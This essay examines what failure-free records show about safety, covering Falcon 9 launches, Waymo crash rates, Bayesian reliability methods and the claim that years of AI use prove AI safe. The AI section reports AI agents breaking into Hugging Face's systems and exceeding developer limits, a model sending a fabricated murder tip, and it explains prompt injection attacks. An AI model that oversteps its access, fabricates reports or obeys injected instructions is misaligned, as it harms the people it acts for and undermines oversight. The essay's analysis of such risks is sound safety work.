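Falcon 9's first two major accidents show how a design change can introduce a new danger. The rocket's first stage, or booster, usually flies back and lands, and SpaceX reuses it. The upper stage carries the payload to orbit and flies only once. Its oxygen tank contains smaller tanks of helium, which maintain pressure as the engine uses its propellants.

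In June 2015, a strut holding one of the helium tanks broke a few minutes after liftoff. The upper stage burst, and SpaceX lost the rocket and a cargo ship bound for the space station. According to Spaceflight Now's *New helium tank for SpaceX crew launches still waiting to fly*, SpaceX stopped using that type of strut and resumed flights later that year. But the rocket was now an upgraded version that used colder, denser propellants to get more performance from the engines.

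In September 2016, an upgraded Falcon 9 exploded on the launch pad before a test firing, destroying a $200 million satellite. Investigators could not find a definite cause. SpaceX's engineers thought that oxygen had most likely frozen in a buckle between a helium tank's aluminium lining and its carbon wrapping, and that friction or breaking fibres had then started the fire. The upgraded rocket used colder oxygen, which probably made this more likely. If so, Falcon 9's flights before the upgrade were almost no evidence about the danger. SpaceX changed how it loaded the propellants and helium, began designing a helium tank without buckles, and flew again in January 2017.

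NASA applied the condition strictly to Falcon 9. Before astronauts could fly, it required seven successful flights of the rocket in the "frozen" form that would carry them. In May 2018, SpaceX launched the first Block 5, a new version of Falcon 9 with stronger engines, a better heat shield and new landing legs. Musk had told reporters that he believed this version would carry astronauts, though he said he could be mistaken. NASA did not count the flight because the rocket did not yet have the redesigned helium tanks.

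By then SpaceX had launched 28 rockets in a row without a failure, but none of them counted towards the seven. They carried the old helium tanks, and the helium system had failed in both accidents. The 28 successes ruled out failure rates above about 10%, while seven successes would rule out only rates above 35%. The 28 flights remained good evidence about parts that had not changed, and NASA said it would use data from the early Block 5 flights in certifying the rocket for crews.

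Seven flights alone would be weak evidence that a rocket is safe enough to carry people. NASA also reviewed the tests of the new tanks and studied a plan to fuel the rocket with the crew aboard. SpaceX loads its very cold propellants in the last hour before launch, and the 2016 explosion had made outside reviewers nervous about having people aboard during loading. The NASA Engineering and Safety Center found a few possible causes of an accident that nobody had recognised, even though SpaceX had been launching successfully for more than a year. Brent Jett, a former shuttle commander on NASA's safety advisory panel, thought the plan was workable if SpaceX could control those dangers. Unlike the shuttle, the crew capsule also had engines that could carry it away from an exploding rocket.

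NASA certified Falcon 9 for uncrewed missions in two steps, Category 2 in 2015 and Category 3 in 2018, according to Futurism's *Moving on Up* (2018). When Falcon 9 reached Category 3, it had 34 successes in a row, but only six were on the Block 5 version, SpaceNews reported. SpaceX did not say which route to certification it took. If only Block 5 flights counted, it must have taken a route with fewer flights and more review. If earlier versions also counted, NASA defined a common configuration more loosely for satellites than for astronauts.

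### About 300 successes and then a leak

After returning to flight in January 2017, Falcon 9 had no launch failure for seven and a half years. The 700th launch of a Falcon rocket took place on 13 September 2026, according to Spaceflight Now's *Live coverage* (2026), a total that probably includes the larger Falcon Heavy. That total implies that the failure-free run reached at least about 300 launches.

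On 11 July 2024, the upper stage of a Falcon 9 leaked liquid oxygen and released SpaceX's Starlink internet satellites in too low an orbit. The satellites soon fell into the atmosphere.

By the rule of three, 300 successes rule out failure rates above about 1% with 95% confidence, a limit about 12 times lower than the 11.7% from the shuttle's 24 flights. A rocket that fails once in 300 launches on average would still have a 37% chance of completing 300 without a loss. The day before the leak, an observer who had started from Laplace's assumption that all failure rates are equally likely would have put the chance of at least one failure in the next 240 launches at 44%. The July failure was therefore no great surprise to anyone who used the record to estimate a failure rate.

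The record was much less useful for predicting how the rocket would fail. The limit applies to all causes of failure together, so it would be the same whether the most likely cause was a leak, a broken strut or a faulty engine. Engineers also learn less from successful flights about the upper stage than about the booster. They can take a recovered booster apart and look for damage, as NASA did with the shuttle's, but the upper stage burns up in the atmosphere, so they have only the data it sent back. All three accidents in which SpaceX lost a payload, in 2015, 2016 and 2024, began in the upper stage.

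### Stopping to investigate

The July failure was the first of four upper-stage problems in 19 months (Wall, 2026, *When will SpaceX's Falcon 9 rocket return to flight*). Three involved the deorbit burn, in which the stage fires its engine after releasing the payload so that it comes down in a chosen area. In March 2025 SpaceX also lost a booster after landing, which Wall (2026, *SpaceX grounds its Falcon 9 rocket after a problem*) traces to a fuel leak in one engine.

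| Date | Fault | Response |
|---|---|---|
| July 2024 | Oxygen leak; satellites lost | FAA required an investigation; next launch after 16 days |
| September 2024 | Stage came down outside its target zone after launching a crew | FAA required an investigation; normal flights cleared after 13 days, with one exempted launch in between |
| February 2025 | No deorbit burn; stage fell uncontrolled over Western Europe | FAA required no investigation |
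| March 2025 | Booster caught fire after landing and fell over | SpaceX stopped launches for a week |
| February 2026 | No deorbit burn | SpaceX stopped launches and investigated with the FAA; NASA staff joined the inquiry |

In four of these five cases the payload reached its orbit, so SpaceX could have called the flight a success and kept flying, as NASA did after shuttle flights with burned seals. After three of the four, SpaceX instead stopped flying and looked for the cause.

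Stopping flights did not always end the problem. Deorbit burns went wrong in September 2024, February 2025 and February 2026. The three faults may have had different causes, but if they shared one, the 2024 investigation did not remove it. The FAA decided that the February 2025 fault was within what SpaceX's licence allowed, but that decision did not establish why the engine had failed to fire.

Falcon 9's failure rate depends on which of these faults people count. SpaceX launched 165 Falcon 9 rockets in 2025 and had no failures by the measure of payloads reaching orbit. Wall's article on the grounding mentions only one significant anomaly that year, the lost booster, but his other article from the same week also lists the missed deorbit burn of February 2025. Between the July 2024 leak and February 2026, there were three upper-stage faults in about 240 launches, or 1 in 80. That figure is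 slightly too high because the period ends with a fault, but it is far above the rate at which SpaceX lost payloads. Payload owners can reasonably ignore a stage that falls in the wrong place, but engineers estimating how reliably the upper-stage engine restarts need to count it.

### Flying often without a crew

Falcon 9 resumed flying after the 2026 grounding, and *SpaceX launches classified Space Force mission on 2nd leg of spaceflight doubleheader* (Wall, 2026) reports 125 launches that year by the end of November. At the 2025 pace, SpaceX makes 24 launches in less than eight weeks, while the shuttle took nearly five years to make the 24 that preceded the Challenger disaster.

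Most Falcon 9 launches carry SpaceX's own satellites, 122 of 165 in 2025. In the July 2024 failure, SpaceX therefore lost some replaceable satellites and discovered a fault in a kind of rocket that also carries astronauts. NASA could not learn from the shuttle this way because every flight put a crew at risk.

However, a long record of similar launches is weaker evidence about unusual ones. Boosters also age. One that launched a classified mission in November 2026 was on its 27th flight. The successes of newer boosters can't show how a part wears after that many flights, just as a new turbine blade couldn't show Feynman when an old one would crack.

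Falcon 9 has lost three payloads in about 700 launches, counting the explosion on the pad. That is about 1 in 230, compared with 1 in 68 for the shuttle. The difference could be due to chance. If the two vehicles' five losses had been spread at random over all their launches, the shuttle would have had at least two of them about 1 time in 5. The comparison also counts lost satellites for Falcon 9 and lost crews for the shuttle. An astronaut on Falcon 9 may survive the loss of the rocket, because the capsule can escape, but also faces dangers in orbit and during the return that a count of launches leaves out.

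This record is still far too short to support a claim like the one NASA's managers made before Challenger, that the shuttle would fail once in 100,000 flights. By the rule of three, SpaceX would need 300,000 launches without a failure, which would take about 1,800 years at the 2025 pace.

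## Driverless taxis and counted miles

Driverless taxi companies accumulate exposure much faster than any launch company. Their cars have now driven hundreds of millions of miles, and the record of human drivers on the same streets provides a baseline for judging them.

### The 275 million miles

Kalra and Paddock calculated how far driverless cars would have to drive to prove their safety in *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 study for the RAND Corporation, a US research institute. American drivers had caused 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. By the rule of three again, driverless cars would need to drive 3 divided by 0.0000000109, or 275 million, miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that their death rate was no higher. Google's 55 test cars had driven about 1.3 million miles by then.

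A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need about 12.5 years to cover that distance. One death would raise the requirement to about 435 million miles, and three would raise it to about 711 million. Measuring the death rate to within 20%, instead of only putting a limit on it, would take about 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years for the same fleet. Injuries are much more common, at 77 reported per 100 million miles, so about four million miles without one would be enough to show that the cars match human drivers on injuries.

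Kalra and Paddock concluded that no company could prove its cars safe by test-driving them before release. In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a message to a system-safety mailing list, Ladkin (2025) complained that they had not mentioned Butler and Finelli or Littlewood and Strigini, who had found the same obstacle in aviation more than 20 years earlier.

### Waymo's crashes up to June 2026

Waymo, the driverless-taxi company that grew out of Google's self-driving car project, got its miles by carrying paying passengers. By the end of June 2026 it had driven 271.3 million miles with nobody at the wheel in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta, including about 50 million in the previous three months.

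Waymo publishes its crash rates next to those of human drivers in the same areas. The table converts the rates into numbers of crashes. Its intervals reflect only the chance variation in Waymo's counts, because the human rates come from billions of miles and are much less affected by chance.

| Worst outcome of the crash | Waymo | Expected of human drivers | Reduction | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
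| Serious injury or death | 3 | 58 | 95% | 85% to 99% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 80 | 437 | 82% | 77% to 85% |
| Any reported injury | 183 | 1,024 | 82% | 79% to 85% |

The size of the reduction depends heavily on the type of crash. Waymo's cars had 15 injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, against 404 expected, and seven with pedestrians, against 93. They had 88 front-to-rear injury crashes, against 169 expected, a reduction of only 48%. Those 88 make up nearly half of all Waymo's injury crashes, but the count includes crashes regardless of fault, such as those in which another driver hit a Waymo from behind.

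A Waymo study of the first 7.1 million miles, summarised in *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026), found 80% fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had. The reduction is almost the same after 38 times as many miles.

### Why these counts are informative

The shuttle's 24 flights without a loss could only put a limit on the risk. Waymo's record contains 183 injury crashes, enough to estimate their rate to within about 15%. Someone who began with a very high or very low opinion of the cars would have to revise it substantially.

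Judging the safety of driverless taxis from their crashes requires knowing how many miles they drove. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) found that counts of incidents with autonomous vehicles rose slightly over time while the rate per mile fell, though chance could explain either trend. The incidents came from several places but the 23.4 million miles came only from California, so the paper warns against comparing its rate of 1.67 incidents per million miles with the human crash rate.

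Waymo also has less freedom than most companies to decide what counts as a failure. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator, requires operators of driverless cars to report crashes, even those with only minor damage. In 41% of the collisions Waymo reported with other vehicles or objects, the impact changed the vehicles' speed by less than 1 mile per hour. Human drivers do not report about 60% of property-damage crashes and 32% of injury crashes to the police.

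Measuring several outcomes helps rule out confounds. Waymo's cars drive some miles with no occupants to injure, which would lower the injury count even if the cars drove no better than people. But a Waymo's airbags fire whether or not anyone is inside, and crashes with airbag deployment fell by the same 82%.

Insurance claims provide a partly separate check. The reinsurer Swiss Re, working with Waymo, compared claims against Waymo over 25.3 million miles with claims against human drivers. According to *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026), Waymo had 88% fewer claims for property damage and 92% fewer for bodily injury. When Waymo was compared only with people driving the newest cars, the reductions were 86% and 90%, so the age of the average car explains little of the difference.

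### Deaths

Waymo does not publish a separate death rate because it has not driven enough miles for a statistically significant comparison. At the national rate that Kalra and Paddock used, human drivers would have caused about three deaths over 271.3 million miles.

Waymo's published category of serious injury includes deaths, so at most three of the crashes it has classified were fatal. If none were, the 95% upper limit on its death rate is 1.10 per 100 million miles, almost exactly the national rate for human drivers. If all three crashes killed one person each, the limit is about 2.9. Neither figure shows that Waymo's cars kill fewer people than average drivers do. The national rate is also an imperfect comparison because it includes freeways, while Waymo has driven mostly on city streets.

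The fall in serious injuries is a good reason to expect fewer deaths if the two fall together. That is plausible, but less certain because the results differ by crash type. Waymo had nine head-on crashes in which an airbag deployed, where 13 were expected, and that difference could be chance.

Waymo has also reconstructed fatal crashes between human drivers in Chandler, Arizona, and simulated them with its software in place of one of the drivers. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started the crash, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. Waymo can gather this evidence without waiting for its own cars to be in fatal crashes, but the results depend on how realistically its simulator represents the cars and the people around them.

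### Choosing the human driver

The result depends almost as much on the human benchmark as on the cars. Waymo has a similar rate of injury crashes in all five places, from 0.52 per million miles in Austin to 0.86 in Los Angeles. The human rate ranges from 1.95 in Phoenix to 6.71 in San Francisco. The variation in the human rate is the main reason Waymo's reduction is 90% in San Francisco but 65% in Los Angeles.

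Waymo weights the human crash rates towards the parts of each city where its cars drive most. It also raises the human injury rate to allow for crashes not reported to the police. Without that increase, the reduction in injury crashes would be about 74% instead of 82%. Waymo makes no such adjustment for serious injuries or airbag deployments, so it probably understates those reductions. It cannot yet adjust for the time of day, although crash rates are higher late at night.

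The average human driver is also a modest standard. Alcohol was a factor in about 41% of fatal crashes in the figures that Kalra and Paddock cite, so a car could beat the average while driving worse than a sober, attentive person. Waymo says it can't easily calculate a crash rate for such drivers because nobody knows how many miles they drive.

### New cities, new software and recalls

Waymo reports a 100% reduction in serious crashes in three places, but the evidence behind that figure varies greatly from place to place. The last column of the table gives the highest rate of serious crashes compatible with having recorded none, calculated with the rule of three.

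| Place | Miles | Serious crashes expected of human drivers | Waymo's crashes | Upper limit, as a share of the human rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Los Angeles | 67.1 million | 10 | 0 | 30% |
| Austin | 21.1 million | 3.6 | 0 | 84% |
| Atlanta | 8.6 million | 1.9 | 0 | 158% |

In Atlanta, even a fleet as dangerous as the average driver would have had about a 15% chance of having no serious crashes. The cars' injury rate there is close to their rate elsewhere, which is a better reason to trust them.

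None of the five places gets much snow, so their record provides little evidence about icy roads. Quartz (2026) also reports analysts' concern that the cars travel only on city roads that Waymo has mapped in advance.

The software has also changed. Waymo combines the miles of all its versions because dividing them would leave too few for each, whereas NASA counted only a rocket's flights in a common configuration. The fleet has grown quickly, so recent versions account for a large share of the total. Waymo drove about 100 million of the 271 million miles in the first half of 2026. A fault introduced in the latest update could still go unnoticed in the total. It would also be in every car that received the update, so the miles are less independent than the formulas assume. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022) finds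 that, after a long failure-free run, assuming independence can give the most optimistic confidence that an assessor's beliefs allow.

Some faults do not show up in injury counts. In May 2025 Waymo recalled the software in about 1,200 cars after some had hit gates, chains and similar barriers at low speed. In December 2025 it announced another software recall because its cars had driven past stopped school buses, a problem NHTSA was already investigating. Nobody was hurt in either set of incidents. Passing a stopped school bus without hitting a child is a near miss, so it does not change the crash rate either.

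Waymo's staff wrote most of the studies and chose the methods, and the company supplies the mileage. In June 2025, Waymo (2025) changed its website to focus on the most severe outcomes, although figures for minor crashes can still be downloaded. Journals have reviewed the main papers, and anyone can check the crash counts against the federal reports. Jonathan Slotkin, a neurosurgeon, independently analyzed nearly 100 million miles and found 91% fewer serious crashes, according to eWeek's *Waymo’s Driverless Cars Cut Serious Crashes by 91%, New Data Shows* (2025). He used Waymo's data, so his analysis tests the calculations more than the mileage figures.

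Waymo bases each decision to release software on a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. It treats the crash data as a later check on that argument, not as proof that its cars are safe enough.

### Carrying confidence forward

Lorenzo Strigini, Peter Bishop, Xingyu Zhao and their colleagues have studied how far a safety record applies to a new city, a new version of the system or the next year. They use conservative Bayesian inference, which assumes the most pessimistic belief consistent with what an assessor has stated.

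In *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020) apply this to the 275 million miles. Suppose an assessor is 90% confident, before any road driving, that a car is 100 times safer than human drivers. In the most pessimistic case, the other 10% is the probability that the car is just barely worse than human drivers, since clean miles would more quickly lower the probability of a more dangerous car. The starting odds are then 9 to 1 that the car is the safe one.

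An assessor who starts 90% confident that the car is safe has odds of 9 to 1, and 95% confidence requires odds of 19 to 1, so the miles without a death must provide a likelihood ratio of 19/9, or about 2.1. The safe car is e^(0.0000000108 × n) times as likely as the other to drive n miles without a death, and this ratio reaches 2.1 at 69 million miles. An assessor who started only 10% confident would need a ratio of 171, which takes 476 million miles.

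Zhao and colleagues then suppose that, after the 69 million clean miles, the company wants to move the car to another city or replace its software. If the assessor is 99% sure that the car will be no worse after the change, the car needs about 19 million more clean miles. If the assessor is only 80% sure, it needs about 170 million more, which exceeds the 69 million it took to reach 90% confidence in the car's safety in the first city.

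A longer record in the first city reduces the required miles only up to a point. After that, the most pessimistic explanation is that the car is almost perfect in the first city but dangerous in the second, and the required miles start to rise again.

In an example from *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026), a car stays in one city as winter turns to summer. Difficult conditions fall from 14% of driving situations to 9%, so the assessor is 90% sure that summer is no more dangerous. In this case, 1,000 winter situations without a failure provide as much evidence of safety in summer as about 120 summer situations without one.

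These examples assume records without failures, but real fleets have failures, and the details of those failures matter. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) considers a safety monitor that can brake needlessly or fail to brake when it should. If the log records only that the monitor failed, and not how, even a cautious use of the data can make the monitor look safer than it is.

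Predicting the next period of driving is easier than proving a very low death rate. *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation* (Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, 2022) shows that an assessor who starts 92% confident that a vehicle has no dangerous design fault can, once it has driven some distance without a mishap, be 95% confident that it will drive another five times that distance without one. For a fleet of constant size, two months without a mishap justify that confidence for the next ten months. If the fleet grows by the same number of vehicles each month, it covers the distance sooner, and a year without a mishap justifies that confidence for only about another year and a half.

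Bishop and his co-authors think such strong starting confidence is reasonable for a few vehicles doing simple work in a protected place, such as heavy trucks in a mine. They do not expect it for cars on public roads, and they offer only an approximation for the first small test fleets.

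## The claim that years of AI use without catastrophe show safety

Far more people use chatbots than ride in driverless taxis, but there is no public count of chatbot uses and harms comparable to Waymo's count of miles and crashes. The argument that chatbots are safe starts from the looser observation that hundreds of millions of people have used AI models since OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and that no catastrophe has followed.

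The strongest form of the argument also draws on failed predictions. Critics warned of disaster from one model after another. Developers released the models anyway, and people used them on an enormous scale, some intending harm, but the disasters did not happen. People who repeatedly predict disasters that do not happen should lose credibility.

Years of AI use without catastrophe are good evidence against some forecasts. Suppose three forecasters put the chance of a catastrophe by now at 90%, 10% and 1%. The clean record is about ten times as probable on the 1% forecast as on the 90% forecast, but only 1.1 times as probable as on the 10% forecast. So it gives little reason to revise the view that a catastrophe was possible but unlikely by now.

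### Who makes the claim

David Sacks, a technology investor who was then the White House adviser on AI, wrote on X in August 2025 that "the Doomer narratives were wrong". Marginal Revolution's *David Sacks is correct* (2025) reproduced the post with approval. Sacks mainly attacked the idea that one model would improve itself so fast that it left all others behind. He wrote that the leading models instead scored about the same on benchmarks and that companies kept overtaking each other. Fortune (2025) reported the wider conclusion that the worst prediction, an uncontrollable superintelligence, had not come true.

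Sacks's evidence counts against predictions that a runaway leader would emerge by 2025. It is weak evidence about whether one could emerge later, or about catastrophes that need no single leader, such as an attack using one of several similar models. Axios' *David Sacks' "Goldilocks" scenario* (2025) also quotes his caveat that the race was "highly dynamic so this could change".

AI Central, a newsletter, argued more directly from the track record in October 2026. It compared coverage of AI incidents to coverage of plane crashes, and complained that the "base rate of AI systems functioning without incident goes unreported". The complaint is fair, because a list of failures means little without the number of uses. The newsletter then played down recent incidents one by one. In one, an Anthropic model sent a made-up tip about an unsolved murder to a website, where a spam filter caught it. The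 filter was not part of the model, so judging the model by the harmless outcome repeats the mistake Dillon and Tinsley's volunteers made about near misses.

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor compare AI to electricity and the internet, and call catastrophic misalignment by far the most speculative risk they discuss. They expect that a system would have to perform reliably in less critical work long before anyone let it make consequential decisions. NASA treats new rockets this way when it gives them payloads whose loss it can accept. The safeguard works only if low-stakes failures resemble high-stakes ones and people insist on a reliable record first. One reader, annotating the essay on Hypothesis, objected that a very capable system might persuade people to give it access anyway.

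Narayanan and Kapoor do not base their argument on the absence of disaster. After OpenAI's GPT-5 disappointed many users in 2025, they wrote in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, that it was strange for one release to have won them new readers, and asked how good those readers' earlier evidence had been. In a 2026 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they argue that restrictions based on anticipated harms need a stronger justification than restrictions based on demonstrated ones. They cite the US government's attempt to restrict encryption software, which later became the foundation of online banking. They also write that early internet worms did billions of dollars of damage, and that AI-assisted attacks put poorly defended hospitals and power grids at real risk.

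AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* rejects the idea that people can label some risks speculative and then give them low priority. Waiting for demonstrated harm is reasonable when the first harms are small enough to learn from, but not when the first harm could be the catastrophe people are trying to prevent.

### Gradual release and GPT-2

In *How we think about safety and alignment*, OpenAI says it once expected artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that can do cognitive tasks as well as people, to arrive in a sudden jump. It now sees AGI as one point in a series of steadily more useful systems, and concludes that the way to make the next system safe is to learn from the current one in use, an approach it calls iterative deployment.

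The case for iterative deployment relies on finding failures, whereas the claim that years without catastrophe show safety relies on their absence. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model trained for long-running tasks that failed, during limited use by staff, in ways the company's evaluations had not captured. OpenAI paused access, used the failures to build new evaluations and monitoring, and then restored limited access. The company took this as support for iterative deployment. The episode also shows that the earlier evaluations had a gap, which OpenAI could discover because the failures were visible and recoverable.

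OpenAI calls lessons from earlier models "useful but not definitive" for future systems. In its 2023 post on planning for AGI, it said it would act as if the risks were existential, and would significantly change its plans for continuous deployment if the balance of benefits and harms shifted.

OpenAI now cites GPT-2 as a case of "outsized caution". GPT-2 was a language model, a program that continues a piece of text. In February 2019 OpenAI released only a small version because, according to The Decoder, it feared that people would use such models to produce deceptive or abusive text at scale. It then released larger versions in stages. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019), OpenAI's report on the process, explains that the gaps between releases left time to study risks and benefits as the models grew. Speaking to MIT Technology Review, Oren Etzioni, who ran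 the Allen Institute for AI, praised the gradual release but questioned "whether all the fanfare was warranted".

When OpenAI released the largest version of GPT-2 in November 2019, it reported "no strong evidence of misuse so far". That evidence came from the smaller versions, since outsiders had not had general access to the largest. It also covered only misuse that people could detect, and propaganda written with GPT-2 could easily have gone unnoticed. OpenAI's own detector identified about 95% of the largest model's text, which the company thought too low for the detector to be used alone. If one text in 100 came from GPT-2 and the detector was also right about 95% of human texts, about five out of six texts it flagged would have been written by people.

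OpenAI also had evidence from researchers at Cornell University, who asked people how credible they found the models' text. The largest model scored 6.91 out of 10, against 6.72 for the second largest and 6.07 for the third. OpenAI cited the small gain over the second-largest model as a reason to release the largest. The gain over the third-largest model was more than four times as big, so the choice of baseline mattered, as it had when NASA compared each burned seal with the last one it had accepted.

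OpenAI's original warning extended beyond GPT-2. In August 2019, the company wrote that the problems of large models would grow over time. According to Fortune (2025), Miles Brundage, its former head of policy research, objected that the staged release of GPT-2 was already iterative deployment and accused the company of rewriting history "in a concerning way". On his account, GPT-2 is an example of gradual release working as intended. An absence of harm after precautions cannot show that they were unnecessary unless someone knows what would have happened without them.

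### Three claims in one

"Years of use show that AI is safe" can mean that everyday use rarely causes grave harm, that catastrophe from present models can be ruled out for practical purposes, or that future models will be safe. The scale of use supports the first claim much better than the other two.

For everyday use, the relevant exposure is the number of users, taken here as a round 300 million. If AI killed or seriously injured one user in 1,000 each year, there would be 300,000 cases a year, which hospitals, courts and insurers could hardly miss. At one in a million, there would be 300 cases a year. Many of those might look like ordinary suicides, accidents or medical errors, and people might not connect them to a chatbot. The record therefore rules out a high rate of grave harm, but not a rate that would mean hundreds of deaths and serious injuries a year.

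The number of conversations without catastrophe is a poor measure of safety, because hardly any requests for recipes or emails could have led to mass death. The relevant cases are those in which a capable person tried to use a model for mass harm, or a model had both the access and the tendency to cause it. Nobody knows how many such cases there have been. Many of them may also have ended without catastrophe only because the models lacked the ability, so the clean record may reflect that limitation rather than safety.

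A few years without a catastrophe are very weak evidence that AI is safe. If four such years are treated as independent trials, they are compatible, at the 95% confidence level, with a risk of up to 53% a year. The chance of four years without a catastrophe would be 66% if the annual risk were 10%, and 96% if it were 1%. Someone who initially thought those two risks equally likely should now be about 59% confident in the lower one. Even this overstates the evidence, because the models changed throughout the period and the newest have been in use for only a fraction of it.

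Future models have no record, so the third claim depends on how danger grows with capability. Astral Codex Ten's *OpenAI's "Planning For AGI And Beyond"* describes an argument OpenAI's defenders might make for moving fast early on. On this argument, global warming gets worse with every half degree, but AI becomes dangerous only at some specific point, and GPT-3 didn't hurt anyone. If that is right, GPT-3's harmlessness is no evidence about models past that point, because a clean record so far is equally likely whether or not those models are dangerous (a likelihood ratio of 1).

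If danger grows gradually, as OpenAI assumes, the past is a better guide to future risk. Small failures should then appear before large ones, so incidents that stopped short of catastrophe become the main evidence, and developers would have to look for a trend in them.

### No catastrophe is not the same as no incidents

AI systems have been involved in many incidents. A self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian in 2018, and a family has blamed a chatbot for their child's suicide. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

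Two public collections try to track harms from AI. People submit reports of harms and near harms to the AI Incident Database, mostly based on news articles, and editors review them. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries, runs a monitor that uses software to find and sort news stories about AI incidents and about hazards that could lead to them.

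Both collections are good evidence that particular kinds of harm occur, but neither can give a rate, because they do not record how often people use each system. A rising count could mean more dangerous AI, more use or more attention from journalists. Both collections also miss failures that no reporter hears about and undisclosed failures inside companies, so a falling count would not prove that AI is safe.

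AI incidents are better evidence about the risk of catastrophe when they have the same cause as the catastrophe would. A wrong recipe has little to do with mass death, but an agent getting around the limits its developers set is more relevant, because a loss of control would probably involve the same behaviour with greater access or ability.

### The inference inside a safety case

Arguments from past use also appear in formal safety cases. Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, reviewed 112 studies and set out reusable forms of argument. One of their example arguments is that a new version of a language model is safe because people have used its two predecessors safely for over a year and it does at least as well on the same safety benchmarks.

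The example leaves out how anyone established that the earlier versions were safe. If "safe" means only that nobody reported a disaster, the argument has all the problems of the public claim. The benchmarks are supposed to connect the old record to the new model, but they can do so only for the dangers they measure. A model that can do something new may be dangerous in a way that no earlier version could have been.

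Small risks also add up across upgrades. Suppose each new version has a 5% chance of introducing a serious danger that neither the benchmarks nor a year of use would reveal. Each upgrade would look safe on its own, but the chance that ten in a row introduced no such danger would be only about 60%.

In a second example from Lee and colleagues, a new model is accepted because it matches widely used ones such as ChatGPT and Gemini on safety benchmarks. If the developers of those models argued the same way, each would be relying on the others. Lee and colleagues found this weakness across the studies they reviewed, which often didn't state how well the safety of the baseline had been assured. They also warn that induction cannot guarantee future behaviour and that no single kind of reasoning is enough, so they expect people to combine arguments like those in their examples with other kinds.

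Boeing used a similar argument for a flight-control system on the 737 MAX. According to *Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026), the company told regulators that the system's good performance in a military tanker was sufficient evidence. But the tanker's version differed in important ways from the airliner's, which relied on a single sensor. When that sensor gave false readings, the system repeatedly pushed the nose down. Two airliners crashed, in 2018 and 2019.

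### Which AI anomaly resembles a burned seal?

Several critics compare AI companies to NASA before Challenger. Barkett, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development*, argue that each generation of AI released without catastrophe makes it harder to ask for stricter standards for the next. They want developers to treat past releases as "precedent rather than proof" and to produce fresh evidence of safety for each generation.

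They go too far in calling the inference from no disaster to safety "logically invalid". A clean record doesn't prove safety, but it can be strong evidence when there has been enough relevant exposure. Their three cases, Challenger, the Three Mile Island nuclear accident and the 737 MAX, also all ended in disaster. As they acknowledge, such cases show how organisations drift towards failure but not how often that drift ends in disaster. To estimate that, they would also need organisations that drifted in the same way and had no accident.

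In *Reflections on safety*, on the OECD's website, a former spacecraft engineer applies Feynman's point about warnings to general-purpose AI models. These models often behave in ways their developers did not expect, so the engineer argues that developers do not understand them well enough to rule out grave failures. The engineer also cites with approval the US Navy's record of losing no submarine certified under its SUBSAFE programme since the programme began in 1963. That record can be compared with the Navy's losses outside the programme, one submarine just before it began and another, uncertified, in 1968.

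The comparison with spaceflight holds only if an AI anomaly is a measurable departure from the design and a step towards disaster, and if people have gradually stopped treating it as a failure.

In a prompt injection attack, someone hides instructions in, say, a web page or an email, and an AI model follows them as if they came from its user. Willison (2025), in *The Normalization of Deviance in AI*, quotes the security researcher Johann Rehberger, who says that companies let untrusted model output trigger consequential actions and drop human oversight "because 'it worked last time'". He says they "confuse the absence of a successful attack with the presence of robust security".

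Testers can measure how often such attacks succeed, as inspectors could measure erosion. But unlike the gas in a booster, an attacker can choose when to act. Years without incident may mean only that nobody had a good enough reason to attack, so test results are better evidence about the weakness than the record is. An attack would probably lead to theft or damage. A catastrophe would require the model to control something far more dangerous than an inbox.

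Agents that exceed their limits are closer to the kind of catastrophe critics fear, and Barkett and colleagues point to the Hugging Face break-in. This warning resembles the one NASA had, but the response does not clearly match NASA's. After the failures of its long-running model, OpenAI stopped, changed its monitoring and evaluations, and resumed on a limited scale, which is more than NASA did about the seals after 51-B. Feynman would still have asked whether the company could put a limit on how bad the next failure might be.

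False statements by chatbots fit the comparison least well, because developers never had a standard of zero errors to depart from. Developers discover much of what a model can do only after training it, and often have no specification for judging whether a behaviour is a fault.

Barkett and colleagues accept that they have no "smoking gun". Researchers' resignations and revised safety policies could mean that companies are drifting, but they could also mean that companies are learning. The paper proposes checking whether companies change their safety rules when new evidence of danger appears, which would suggest learning, or loosen them when competitors release something new, which would suggest drift. It leaves that comparison to future work, although the successive versions of the policies are already public.

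## Whether the models could have caused a catastrophe

A model that lacks the ability to cause a catastrophe will have a clean record whether or not it would cause one if it could. Ability is therefore the main confound in the claim that years of AI use without catastrophe show safety. Similarly, a company can't judge whether to give an employee the password to its bank account from the fact that the employee never stole from the account while having no access to it.

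### Putting ability into the calculation

Let c be the chance that, in a given month, at least one model in use is able to cause a catastrophe. Let h be the chance that a catastrophe would then happen in that month, either because somebody used the model for it or because the model acted on its own. The risk in that month is c × h. Since c changes as models improve, each month needs its own value, and the chance of getting through n months is

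P(clean record) = (1 − c₁h) × (1 − c₂h) × … × (1 − cₙh).

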